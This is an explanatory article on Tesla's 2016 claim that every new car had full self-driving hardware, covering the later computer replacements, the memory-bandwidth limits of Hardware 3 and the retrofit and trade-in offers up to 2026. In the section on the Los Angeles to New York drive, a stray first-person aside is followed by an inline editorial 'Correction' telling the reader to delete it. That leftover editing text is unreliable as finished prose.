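# Tesla's 2016 claim that all its new cars had full self-driving hardware, and the question of upgrading Hardware 3

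## The October 2016 announcement and the cars it described

On 19 October 2016 Tesla, an American electric car maker, announced that every car leaving its factory had the hardware needed to drive itself. That month it also began selling Full Self-Driving (FSD), a package of driving software. Nobody who paid for FSD in 2016 received a car that could drive itself, because the software was to come later. Tesla has changed the hardware several times since. In April 2026 Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that cars with Hardware 3 (HW3), the computer Tesla fitted from early 2019 to early 2023, cannot drive without a person watching the road. Their owners are left asking what Tesla promised and whether it will replace parts in their cars.

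### What a car needs in order to drive itself

A self-driving car needs sensors to observe the road, a computer, software that turns sensor readings into steering and braking, and legal permission to operate without a driver. Designs differ most visibly in their sensors. Cameras are good at showing what an object is. Radar bounces radio waves off objects and is good at measuring how fast those objects are moving. Ultrasonic sensors use sound to detect things close to the car. Lidar uses laser pulses. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes a spinning lidar unit on the roof of a Waymo robotaxi. Its pulses bounce back from the road, storefronts and other vehicles, and the car uses them to build a detailed 3D model of the street.

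Software is the easiest of these ingredients for a carmaker to change after the sale. Tesla was already sending updates to its cars over wireless networks in 2016. A new computer or new cameras require a retrofit, in which a technician replaces the old parts in the car.

Engineers rate how much of the driving a system does on a scale from 0 to 5. When Tesla made its announcement, the current edition of the scale was *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), which the engineers' society SAE International had published one month earlier.

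| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
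| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

Supervised FSD steers, brakes and navigates while a driver watches the road and stands ready to take over, so it is Level 2. Unsupervised FSD would drive with nobody watching, which requires at least Level 3, or at least Level 4 if the car can't rely on a person to step in. Level 5 is much harder still, because it allows no restrictions by weather, time of day or geography. The only exceptions are roads that a human couldn't drive either, such as those under flood water or glare ice. A robotaxi that drives with an empty front seat, but only within one city, is Level 4.

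SAE International assigns levels to driving features, which combine hardware and software, so cameras and a computer have no level of their own. A company that describes its hardware as capable of Level 5 is therefore making a forecast about software that somebody still has to write. No test could settle that forecast outright. A later edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that no complete set of tests can verify a feature's level, which expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. In both editions, SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for anything from a car with no driver to a car that does some part of the driving.

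### What Tesla claimed

Tesla (2016) said in a post on its website that all vehicles in production, "including Model 3", would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety substantially greater than a human driver's. (The Model 3, Tesla's cheaper car, was not yet on sale.) On a call with reporters the same day, Musk used SAE's terms, saying that all cars leaving the factory, about 2,000 a week, had the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy". This is according to the transcript in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

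The equipment in question later became known as Hardware 2 (HW2). It consisted of:

- eight cameras, which together saw all the way around the car and up to 250 metres away. Three of them faced forward, as Fehrenbacher (2016), in *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, reported; older Teslas had a single camera.
- twelve ultrasonic sensors, with nearly twice the range of the previous ones.
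- one forward-facing radar, which Tesla said could see through heavy rain, fog, dust and even the car ahead.
- a computer with more than 40 times the power of its predecessor. Electrek (2016), a news site about electric cars, identified it as an Nvidia product.

HW2 had no lidar. In *4 Reasons Why Tesla's Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters*, Korosec (2016) pointed out that this set Tesla apart from Google, Ford and others then developing driverless cars. At least one report from the day wrongly lists lidar among the equipment.

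Tesla warned in its post that the new cars would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control, all of which the first generation of Autopilot (Tesla's driver-assistance system) already offered. The company wanted to calibrate the new sensors over millions of miles of real driving before turning these features on. Musk tweeted that older cars could not be retrofitted with the new hardware, according to WNYC's *Tesla Has Begun Making All Its New Cars Self-Driving* (2016).

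The announcement makes claims that could be false independently of each other. One is that the eight cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors pick up everything a car needs to drive more safely than a person. Another is that the computer can run the finished software fast enough. If both are true, only software and regulatory approval remain, which is how Musk presented it on the call. Sinclair (2016), in *Tesla adds 'Level 5' autonomous hardware*, quotes Musk as saying that validating the software and getting approval would take some time, "but the foundation is laid" for full autonomy at least twice as safe as a person.

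If Tesla was too optimistic only about the software, buyers can wait for it, but if it was wrong about the cameras or the computer, waiting doesn't help and somebody has to pay for a retrofit. The claim about the computer was also the harder one to justify in 2016, because nobody can say with much confidence how much computing power a program needs before the program exists.

The safety standard was uncertain too. Wilkins, in *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Self-Driving Tech Already as Good as a Human*, reported that Musk said on a later earnings call that the system could reach full autonomy at a human level or better, but that regulators might require it to be much safer than a human. The margin could be 50 percent or 1,000 percent, and Musk doubted that regulators themselves knew. Hardware good enough for a 50 percent margin may well not be good enough for 1,000 percent.

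### What buyers could order

Every new car had the HW2 equipment, but using it cost extra. Electrek reported that Enhanced Autopilot, which used four of the eight cameras, cost $5,000, and that full self-driving (FSD), which used all eight, brought the total to $8,000. Thomas LoSavio, who later sued Tesla, paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and another $3,000 for FSD on a new Model S in early 2017.

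The description beside the order button was more careful than Musk's. Korosec quotes it as promising self-driving in "almost all circumstances", slightly less than Level 5, which requires a car to drive itself wherever a person could drive. Business Insider India's *Elon Musk* (2016) reproduces the description's warning that the feature depended on extensive software validation and regulatory approval, and that Tesla could not know exactly when each element would become available. On the order page, Tesla also said owners could earn money with their self-driving cars only on a "Tesla Network", with details to follow the next year. Nothing in those passages suggested that the car might need different hardware.

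Regulatory approval was only partly outside Tesla's control, because a carmaker has to apply for it. In the California case, LoSavio presented evidence that Tesla had not applied to deploy a vehicle of Level 3 or higher in that state, a necessary step towards approval of a fully self-driving car. So it is hard to blame slow regulators for the delay, at least in California.

According to *Tesla Autopilot*, an encyclopedia article, Tesla removed the FSD option from its website in October 2018, with Musk tweeting that it was "causing too much confusion", and replaced Enhanced Autopilot with FSD in 2019. From then on, buyers who wanted features such as automatic lane changes and exits on highways had to buy FSD, except for a period between 2022 and 2024 when Tesla sold Enhanced Autopilot separately again. In a more recent version of its owner information, *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*,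 Tesla makes full autonomy conditional on reliability "far in excess of human drivers", demonstrated over billions of miles.

### The drive from Los Angeles to New York

Musk told reporters on the call that, in a demonstration by the end of 2017, a Tesla would drive itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York and then park, without anyone touching it, even to charge it. He had tweeted in January 2016 that within two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York.

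In May 2017 a Twitter user asked about the drive. Musk replied that it was still on for the end of the year, that it was "[j]ust software limited", and that any car with HW2 would be able to do it. This repeated the hardware claim in a more specific form, about cars already on the road. Tesla later offered FSD buyers a free replacement for the HW2 computer. Tesla did not complete the drive in 2017. In May 2019 Musk wrote that Tesla "could have gamed" such a trip in 2018, and that when it did the drive in 2019, everyone with FSD would be able to do it too. As of August 2025, according to the California court, Tesla did not dispute that it had still not provided the capability.

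How much does the missed date tell us about the hardware? Not a lot, I would have to be a Tesla engineer to say more

.

*(Correction: the paragraph just above slipped into the first person and should be deleted. The text below replaces it.)*

The missed date is weak evidence about the hardware, because late software would explain it just as well as an underpowered computer. Even a successful trip would have proved little. Scott Miller, then General Motors' director of autonomous vehicle integration, said in 2017 that Level 2 or Level 3 technology could already manage a coast-to-coast highway drive. Musk conceded much the same point in his comment about gaming the trip.

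### The video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video, set to the Rolling Stones' "Paint It, Black", of a Model X driving through streets and along a highway. A caption stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Musk promoted the video on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

In a July 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the team made the self-driving video. Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* gives the details from the transcript. The car used 3D mapping to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during test runs, and one test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park with nobody in it. Elluswamy answered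 "It does not" when a lawyer asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time.

Elluswamy said the team meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, called the video misleading at best, given that neither Tesla nor Musk had mentioned the failures. The testimony bears mainly on the software and on Tesla's candour. It also removes most of the video's value as evidence that HW2 was adequate, because driving a prepared route is far easier than driving any road a person could, but it doesn't show that HW2 was inadequate.

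### Reasons for confidence, and early doubts

Tesla offered reasons for its claim. Musk said on the press call that the company had been testing the hardware for about a year, and that it ran a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that Tesla had built. The cameras and radar covered every direction at once, which no driver can do. The cars would also supply Tesla with data. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Tesla says that as of now it only delivers cars with hardware* (2016), a post on a Utrecht University blog two days after the announcement, estimated that at 2,000 cars a week, Tesla would have more data for its new sensors within half a year than any competitor could hope for. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell University, later argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that because cameras are so much cheaper than lidar,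 Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect data from every car.

This is a good argument that the software would improve, but a much weaker one that the 2016 computer could run the improved software. The Utrecht post opens with the point that one can never be sure that given hardware is sufficient for a certain level of autonomy.

CarAdvice's *GM expert* reported that Miller, the GM director, told Australian journalists in October 2017 that Musk was "full of crap" about Level 5. Miller argued that Tesla's sensors lacked redundancy. A car pulling out at a junction has to know how fast the crossing traffic is moving, and Miller did not want it to rely on a single sensor for that. Radar and lidar both measure speed well and can check each other, while cameras identify the objects. Miller first called Level 5 with only cameras and radar "not physically possible", then conceded that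 one could probably do it with fewer sensors and less robustness, though not with the sensors in a Model S. The Drive noted that GM and Tesla were direct competitors, and GM had chosen lidar for its own cars. The redundancy argument still deserves weight, though the claim of impossibility deserves less because Miller softened it in the same conversation.

Some of Tesla's own engineers voiced doubts too, according to an August 2017 Wall Street Journal report, which The Drive summarised in *Elon Musk's Lofty Autopilot Promises Rankled Tesla Engineers, According to Report*. Electrek's *WSJ casts negative light on Tesla's Autopilot ambitions* quotes the Journal's account of a meeting after the announcement. Several employees recalled someone asking the Autopilot director, Sterling Anderson, how Tesla could brand the product "Full Self-Driving". "This was Elon's decision," Anderson reportedly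 replied. He resigned two months later. The employees were anonymous, and the one engineer the Journal named had left in 2015, before HW2 existed. The story is decent evidence that some staff objected to the name, but it includes little about which part of the hardware, if any, they thought would fall short.

Electrek defended Tesla, arguing that the company had always been clear about the unfinished software and the need for approval, and that Musk had warned that the system might need an upgrade to reach Level 5. That warning also undercuts Tesla's claim, because if the cars might need an upgrade, it was not certain that they already had the necessary hardware. By then Tesla had begun fitting Hardware 2.5, a revised version with more computing power, which it introduced ten months after the announcement.

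## Hardware 2.5 and Hardware 3: new computers and free replacements, 2017 to 2022

### Hardware 2.5

Tesla began fitting HW2.5 in the summer of 2017, at about the time it started building the Model 3. Electrek's *Tesla has a new Autopilot ‘2.5’ hardware suite with more computing power* (2017) broke the news in August, citing sources who said that the new computer had a second graphics processor (GPU), a type of chip well suited to running neural networks. A Tesla spokesperson confirmed the change but called the internal name "an overstatement" and said "HW 2.1" would be closer, because the extra computing and wiring redundancy improved reliability only very slightly. The spokesperson also denied that there was an additional Nvidia Pascal GPU. Electrek (2018) still described a secondary GPU after an owner sent in photographs of the board. WikiChip's *Tesla FSD*, a reference page on the hardware,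 lists the same Nvidia platform with a second node switched on, so HW2.5 probably did add real computing power.

An owner who took an HW2 computer apart had found one main processor and one GPU. Nvidia thought that self-driving on its platform would take two of each, and HW2.5 moved towards that figure. Nvidia's view was a reason to doubt HW2, though not a decisive one, since Nvidia sold the bigger computers and industry estimates for Levels 3 to 5 ranged from 2 to 20 trillion operations per second.

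Tesla told Electrek that it still expected to reach full self-driving "without making any hardware changes to HW 2.0". If it was wrong, which it called "highly unlikely", it said it would upgrade customers to the HW2.5 computer for free. Tesla made this promise to "customers" without mentioning whether they had bought FSD.

### Tesla's own chip

Tesla was already well on the way to replacing both computers. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, it formed a team to design its own chip in February 2016, eight months before the October announcement. The team sent the design for manufacture in August 2017, the same month in which Tesla called a hardware change highly unlikely. HW3 reached new Model S and Model X cars in March 2019 and the Model 3 in April. (The California court's 2025 order dates HW3 to 2021, which is two years too late.)

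The dates don't settle whether Tesla knew in 2016 that HW2 would fall short, because a carmaker has other reasons to design a chip. In slides for a 2019 engineering conference, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, who led the work at Tesla, put the new computer's cost at 0.8 times that of the old one and said that cheaper parts would make a backup affordable. Cutress (2019) noted in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* that the team also told the conference it needed custom hardware to run its neural networks very fast within a limit of 100 watts.

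The slides also list "Retrofit existing HW2.x vehicles" among the goals, and the new board had compatible connectors and fit the old slot behind the glove box. Keeping the slot would have made sense anyway, to avoid redesigning cars in production. Still, Tesla's engineers were probably preparing to replace HW2 while the company's spokesperson was dismissing the possibility.

Musk stopped defending the older computers in August 2018. Electrek's *Tesla’s new Autopilot hardware upgrade will be free for owners* reported that he had announced that people who ordered FSD would get the new computer free, and that Enhanced Autopilot alone didn't need it.

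### Autonomy Day

Tesla presented HW3 to investors on 22 April 2019, at its Autonomy Day event. Fortune (2019) reported Musk as saying that "all Teslas being produced right now" had the technology to drive without human intervention and needed only a software update. Tesla repeated the claim the next day in a Twitter post, which Smart Cities Dive reproduced. Tesla had made the same claim about a different computer in 2016, partly in the same words.

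Musk said that by the middle of 2020, more than a million Teslas would have full self-driving hardware and software reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention", as Gizmodo Australia quotes him. He also predicted driverless robotaxis in some US markets in 2020, according to Deccan Chronicle. *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, an engineer's notes on the event, puts the number of cars with the full set of cameras at 500,000, growing to a million within a year. Most of those 500,000 had HW2 or HW2.5, so the million-car forecast depended on a very large retrofit as well as finished software.

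The engineer Raj Rajkumar predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year* that people would die if Tesla went ahead with the plan, because "in the real world, crazy things happen". Tesla did not launch any driverless robotaxis in 2020.

Nvidia, which was losing Tesla as a customer for these computers, replied in *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*. It objected that Tesla had compared its two-chip computer, which could perform 144 trillion operations per second, with a single Nvidia chip meant for driver assistance. Nvidia's self-driving computer could perform 320 trillion. Nvidia also noted that Tesla was already working on a next-generation chip. Tesla had likewise been designing HW3 when it declared HW2 sufficient, though work on a successor does not prove that HW3 was inadequate.

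### How the Hardware 3 computer works

The HW3 board carries two identical chips, each with its own power supply, memory, storage and operating system. Both receive the images from all the cameras, and each independently computes a plan for what the car should do next. A safety system compares the plans, and the car acts on them if they agree. If one chip or power supply fails, the other should keep working. *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC* praises this arrangement but points out that Tesla did not explain what happens when the computer can't produce a valid plan. The car can hand control to an attentive driver, but without one it needs a way to stop safely.

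Most of the work goes into neural networks. To process an image, a network multiplies numbers from the image by weights it learned in training, and adds up the results, over and over. In the example network that Bannon and colleagues analysed, these multiply-and-add steps made up 99.7 percent of all operations. Tesla therefore put two accelerators on each chip that do little else. Each accelerator is a grid of 96 by 96 units, or 9,216 in all, and every unit performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, at 2 billion cycles a second:

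9,216 × 2 × 2 billion ≈ 36.9 trillion operations per second

That makes about 74 trillion for each chip. Tesla's headline figure of 144 trillion is for both chips together, slightly rounded down. Since both chips work on the same driving task in this design, the second is mainly a backup in case the first fails, and 74 trillion better indicates how large a network the computer can run while keeping that backup.

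The grid can run at full speed only if data reaches it fast enough. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*, each accelerator can read up to 384 bytes per cycle from its own 32 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, or roughly 770 gigabytes a second. The chip's main memory is much larger, but its memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can move to or from the processor each second) is only 68 gigabytes a second. Tesla chose ordinary main memory over faster memory, which was expensive at the time, and had its software load data onto the chip before the accelerators needed it. This works well as long as the networks are small enough, or the data they need next is predictable enough. In 2026, Musk blamed memory bandwidth when he said HW3 could not run Unsupervised FSD.

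Talpes, Das Sarma and colleagues (2020), who designed HW3, report in *Compute Solution for Tesla's Full Self Driving Computer* that it can process up to 2,300 frames (single camera images) a second, 21 times as many as Tesla's previous hardware, at a lower cost. VentureBeat puts HW2.5 at 110 frames a second. Divided among eight cameras, the totals are about 14 frames a second per camera on HW2.5 and nearly 290 on HW3. Power consumption rose only from 57 to 72 watts.

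Tesla made these measurements on the networks it was running at the time. They are convincing evidence that HW2.5 had far too little computing power for what Tesla wanted to do next. They can't show that HW3 had enough for the finished software, which Tesla still had not written in 2019, three years after its original claim.

### Cars in China with the older computer

Some buyers still received HW2.5 after Tesla said that all new cars had the hardware for self-driving. In late February 2020, owners of Model 3 cars from Tesla's new Shanghai factory started comparing their computers with their paperwork. InsideEVs' *Tesla Blames Coronavirus For Model 3 Units In China With HW 2.5* describes how one of them, Shawn Shen, became suspicious because his car did not detect traffic cones. The car's environmental document listed controller number 1462554, but the number on the part itself was 1483112,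 which is HW2.5. TechNode (2020) reported that dozens of owners complained to a consumer watchdog.

Tesla answered on 3 March that the pandemic had disrupted its supply of parts after the factory reopened on 10 February. It promised the affected owners a free HW3 computer and said that everyone who had ordered FSD already had one. For other owners, it said, there was basically no difference in driving experience or safety. A week later, according to *Tesla Is Ordered to Rectify Chip Issue in China-Made Model 3s* (Liao, 2020), China's industry ministry described the cars as illegally assembled and ordered Tesla to fix the problem. *Tesla Replaces Chips in China-Made Cars That Came With Downgraded Hardware* (Dou, 2020) reported that by 18 March Tesla had upgraded hundreds of cars and regulators had imposed no penalty.

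The pandemic can't be the whole explanation. In InsideEVs' *HW 2.5*, two Canadian owners said they received HW2.5 cars in September 2019, months before the outbreak. One had paid for FSD. The other said Tesla had told them it installed HW3 on an "as available" basis. Both were anonymous, but a Dutch owner whose car was delivered the same month also found HW2.5 in it. It looks as though Tesla was using up older computers, or was short of new ones, well before February 2020.

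Chinese owners got HW3 whether or not they had bought FSD, which is more than Tesla offered American owners. The Chinese owners had a document listing the controller's seven-digit part number, which was much easier to check against a car than "the hardware needed for full self-driving." 42HOW's *The story behind mixing Tesla HW2.5 and HW3.0 chips* notes that the equivalent list for imported Model 3s left out the controller number, so their owners could not have proved a mismatch in the same way.

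### The sensors Tesla removed

Tesla also removed sensors. In May 2021 it dropped radar from the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the United States. The Model S and Model X for North America followed in mid-February 2022, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Camera-Based Autopilot for Model S/X, as Radar Dropped* (2022). In October 2022 Tesla announced that it was also dropping the twelve ultrasonic sensors, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y. Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach* gives 2023 for the Model S and Model X.

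Tesla reasoned, according to Electrek (2022), that people built roads for drivers who rely on their eyes, so a car should manage with cameras and neural networks, without radar data causing confusion. Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 miles an hour on cars without radar until May 2022. CarExpert reported that new cars without ultrasonic sensors temporarily lost functions such as automatic parking, which Tesla said it would restore once the cameras performed as well as the sensors.

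The California court found that the 2016 claim stayed on Tesla's Autopilot page from October 2016 until August 2024. Removing sensors doesn't make the claim false, because if cameras alone are enough, cameras with radar were enough too. But Tesla had made a selling point of the radar in 2016, and as late as April 2019 it counted the ultrasonic sensors among the necessary hardware. Evidently it did not know in 2016 which sensors a self-driving car needs. The removals also reduced redundancy, which GM's Scott Miller had considered inadequate even with radar.

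### Who got the new computer free

Tesla tentatively began replacing HW2 and HW2.5 computers in 2019. InsideEVs put the number of eligible cars at about 100,000, and Tesla's mobile technicians did some of the work. Musk had said that the computer was the only difference between HW2.5 and HW3, with "[n]o change to vehicle sensors or wire harness needed", according to Electrek. However, Tesla warns technicians in its service instructions that cars from before August 2018 may need their wiring reworked. Some early cars also needed new cameras, which Tesla offered free to FSD owners, according to Teslarati's *Tesla offering Autopilot Camera Upgrades to owners with FSD capability*.

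The replacements are the best evidence that the 2016 computer was not enough, since Tesla would hardly have given away so many computers if software could have done the job. The remedy worked for people who had bought FSD, in that they got the same computer as in a new car for free and could use the newer features that depended on it, but their cars still could not drive themselves.

Owners who had not bought FSD did not get a free HW3 computer, which mattered little at first because they had no software that needed it. In July 2021, Tesla began renting FSD for $199 a month as an alternative to buying it for $10,000, but owners of HW2 and HW2.5 cars first had to pay $1,500 for HW3. Electrek's *Tesla is charging owners $1,500 for hardware they already paid for* (2021) argued that these owners had already paid for the hardware, because Tesla had sold every car since late 2016 as having what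 it needed for self-driving. Tesla cut the price of the upgrade to $1,000 within days.

Electrek's argument is hard to answer, even though a free computer is easier to justify with a $10,000 purchase than with a $199 subscription that the customer can cancel. The 2016 claim was about every car, and so, on its face, was the 2017 promise of a free upgrade. Tesla had narrowed both to people who bought the software. The terms in Tesla's *AI Computer Installations* are still the same. FSD buyers with the older computers get HW3 free, and subscribers can pay to upgrade.

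Ian Jordan, who owned a Model 3 with HW2.5, challenged the charge in a small-claims court in Washington State. Electrek's *Tesla ordered to upgrade self-driving computer for free due to ‘false advertising’* quotes the judge, Matthew Skau, who wrote that Jordan had relied on Tesla's advertising and then faced "$1,106 in further hardware upgrades in violation of Tesla's false advertising". Tesla sent no one to the hearing, so Jordan won by default and the judge never heard a defence from the company. Tesla quickly paid what the court ordered. ArenaEV covered the ruling in December 2022, a few weeks before Tesla began fitting the successor to HW3.

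## Why Hardware 3 fell short and what its owners have been offered, 2023 to 2026

Tesla began fitting Hardware 4 (HW4, which it also calls AI4) in early 2023, with a faster computer and sharper cameras. On an earnings call on 25 January 2023, Musk said that the cost and difficulty of replacing HW3 with HW4 were "quite significant" and that doing so would not be "economically feasible", InsideEVs reported. FSD buyers with HW3 might have expected a free replacement, since Tesla had given one to buyers with the older computers.

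Musk didn't think owners would need the replacement. He suggested, for argument's sake, that HW3 might end up 200 or 300 percent safer than a human driver, and HW4 500 or 600 percent. Tesla had no finished unsupervised software from which to measure either figure. Musk was assuming that software good enough to drive unsupervised would also be small enough to run on HW3.

### How the software outgrew Hardware 3

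Tesla began developing FSD for HW4 first and adapting it to HW3 afterwards, according to a post in *Discuss*, a Not Tesla App forum thread for Tesla owners. By January 2025, HW3 cars were running a reduced version of the HW4 software. On an earnings call transcribed by Fortune (2025), Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, described the latest HW3 release as "like a baby V13" and said HW3 releases would trail those for HW4.

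On the same call, Elluswamy said that the next version, V14, would have a larger neural network and take more of the preceding drive into account. By July 2025 Tesla was planning a tenfold increase in the network's parameters (its weights), according to AllMind's *TSLA Q2 2025 Earnings Call*. Tesla released V14 for HW4, but HW3 owners had to wait until the summer of 2026 for a cut-down version.

### Musk's answers, 2024 to 2026

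In October 2024, Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, was still saying at a company event that HW3 would be capable of robotaxi service. Musk was less confident on an earnings call later that month. Electrek quotes him as saying "We are not 100% sure" and that there was "some chance" HW3 would not be safe enough for Unsupervised FSD. In that case, according to theautoxone's *LIVE BLOG* (2024), Tesla would give free upgrades to people who had bought FSD. Musk gave no safety threshold and no date for deciding, so owners could not tell when Tesla would have to provide the upgrades.

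Musk dropped the condition on 29 January 2025. When a shareholder asked whether Tesla would need to upgrade HW3 cars, Taneja replied that the company had not given up on HW3. Musk then said "the honest answer" was that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of people who had bought FSD. He said this would be "painful and difficult" but that "we'll get it done", and added that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

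Nine months later, in October 2025, Taneja partly reversed this, saying, "We've not completely given up on hardware 3." Electrek (2025) quoted the remark and noted that Tesla still had no concrete retrofit plan.

On 22 April 2026 Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD" (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He added that Tesla "did think at one point it would have that". Musk had little apparent reason to say this if it weren't true, since putting it right could cost Tesla a lot. He also gave a technical reason, which outsiders can partly check.

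### The memory bottleneck

Musk blamed memory bandwidth. He said that HW3 has only one eighth as much as HW4, and that bandwidth is "the choke point" for an "auto-regressive transformer". A transformer is the kind of neural network that chatbots use. An autoregressive one produces its output piece by piece, feeding each piece back in to produce the next, so the computer has to run the network again for every piece.

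Each run, or pass, needs the network's weights. A network with billions of weights is far too big for HW3's 32-megabyte on-chip memories, so it has to sit in the slower main memory, and the chip has to read the weights in again on every pass. However fast the chip does arithmetic, this sets a ceiling:

passes per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per pass

A network with about two billion weights, at one byte each, would have 2 gigabytes of weights. This size is an illustration, not a figure for any version of FSD. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, gives the published bandwidth as 68 gigabytes a second for an HW3 chip and 224 for HW4. One eighth of HW4's figure is 28 gigabytes a second.

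| Computer | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Maximum passes per second | Distance between passes at 30 metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 at one eighth of HW4 | 28 | 14 | 2.1 metres |
| HW3 as published | 68 | 34 | 0.9 metres |
| HW4 as published | 224 | 112 | 0.3 metres |

If choosing a manoeuvre took ten passes through the network, a car moving at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour) would travel at least 21 metres between decisions with the slowest memory in the table, and less than 3 metres with HW4.

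This ceiling mattered much less for the networks Tesla was running when it designed HW3. Those networks were smaller, and image-processing networks typically apply the same weights to many parts of a picture, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. This is why HW3 could process 2,300 frames a second in 2020 but is too slow for the software of 2026.

Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* describes the bottleneck as impossible to remove with a wireless update. An update can make the neural network smaller, but this also makes it somewhat less capable. Tesla could also try splitting a large network between HW3's two chips. This would at best double the bandwidth, and neither chip could then serve as a complete backup for the other.

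### The fault Musk described in December 2026

The published figures don't match what Musk said in April, because 68 is nearly a third of 224, not an eighth. When an owner asked about HW3's low bandwidth at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that HW4 was meant to have only about three times HW3's bandwidth, according to IT之家. He blamed HW3's shortfall on a controller in its chip that used another company's design, and likened the problem to a hardware defect. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the fault.

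The published figures support Musk's account in that they give roughly the intended third. If the true ratio is one eighth, HW3 gets about 40 percent of its published bandwidth. But the size and cause of the shortfall rest on Musk's word, and a measurement of the chip would be much better evidence.

Tesla had previously attributed HW3's limits to self-driving needing more computing power than it expected. That explanation is still relevant despite the fault, because with a working controller, HW3 would still have had less than a third of HW4's bandwidth, and it's unclear whether even HW4 has enough. If Tesla's engineers knew about the fault by January 2023, Musk's confidence in HW3 that month is hard to excuse, but they may well have noticed it only later, when they tried to run much larger networks.

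### The cameras

Musk said in April that "you also need to replace the cameras unfortunately, to go to Hardware 4". Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) took this as an acknowledgment that neither the computers nor the cameras in millions of cars were good enough for driving without supervision, which is a little broader than what he said.

HW3's cameras have a lower resolution, which limits the distance at which they can make out objects. With half as many pixels across the same field of view, a car has to be twice as close to an object for its cameras to capture it in the same detail. Tesla may have concluded that the resolution is too low for unsupervised driving, or the old cameras may be a poor match for software trained on sharper images. Musk didn't say which, so his remark is weaker evidence against the cameras than against the computer.

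### Retrofits

Replacing cameras makes the job much bigger than the earlier switch to HW3, which for most cars meant putting a new computer in the old slot. Musk said in April that doing the work at service centres would be "extremely slow and inefficient", and that Tesla would instead need "micro-factories", small production lines in major metropolitan areas. He expected that converting every HW3 car would eventually make sense, because the cars could then join Tesla's robotaxi fleet.

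Tesla showed little sign of preparing for the retrofits. Billionaires.Africa (2026) noted that Musk gave no construction timeline or indication that Tesla had chosen sites, and that no HW3 owner had yet received a retrofit. Earlier on the same call, Taneja explained why Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026. He mentioned six factories starting up, AI infrastructure, a chip plant and solar manufacturing equipment, but not retrofits.

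Musk also left out the word "free" in April. He had promised FSD buyers a free upgrade in October 2024, but now said Tesla would be "offering the ability to upgrade the car". He may not have intended any change, but his answer didn't make clear who would pay.

In July 2026 an analyst asked whether Tesla still planned to upgrade HW3 cars to HW4. According to AllMind's transcript, Musk replied that upgrading would be "financially sensible at some point", but that Tesla would want to use its next-generation computer. That could be an improved HW4 chip, due around mid-2027, or its successor, AI5, which would go first into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026) called the answer a stall.

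A car that gets HW4 now might need another computer in a few years, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. But the wait takes up a good part of the car's life. Someone who bought an HW3 car in spring 2019 will have had it for eight years by mid-2027.

Shareholders tried again in October. Before each earnings call, they can submit questions and vote on them through a platform called Say. One question asked when HW3 owners would know whether they could upgrade for free, and when Tesla would provide a clear plan. It ranked fifth, with 557 votes representing 652,900 shares, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's head of investor relations skipped it but read out nine others, including some that ranked lower. No analyst brought it up either. If the April plan had still been going ahead, Tesla could easily have repeated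 it.

After the December meeting, Schock (2026) concluded in *Tesla HW3* that the retrofit was practically no longer an option. Schock inferred this from Musk's offer of other remedies. Musk does not appear to have withdrawn the promise, but as of early December 2026, Tesla had announced no price, starting date or location for the work.

### Trade-ins and transfers

In April Musk also told FSD buyers that Tesla was offering "a discounted trade-in" for a car with HW4, but he did not say how large the discount was. In December a shareholder asked about transferring FSD, which would let owners keep the package when they move to a new car. Musk agreed that HW3 owners would get a transfer or a discount, but he set out no terms. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) also describes the offer as a discount for FSD buyers who switch to a new car.

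Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* that Tesla still stated on its website that its transfer programme had ended on 31 March. An owner who relied on Musk's answer that week would therefore have found that it contradicted the company's published policy.

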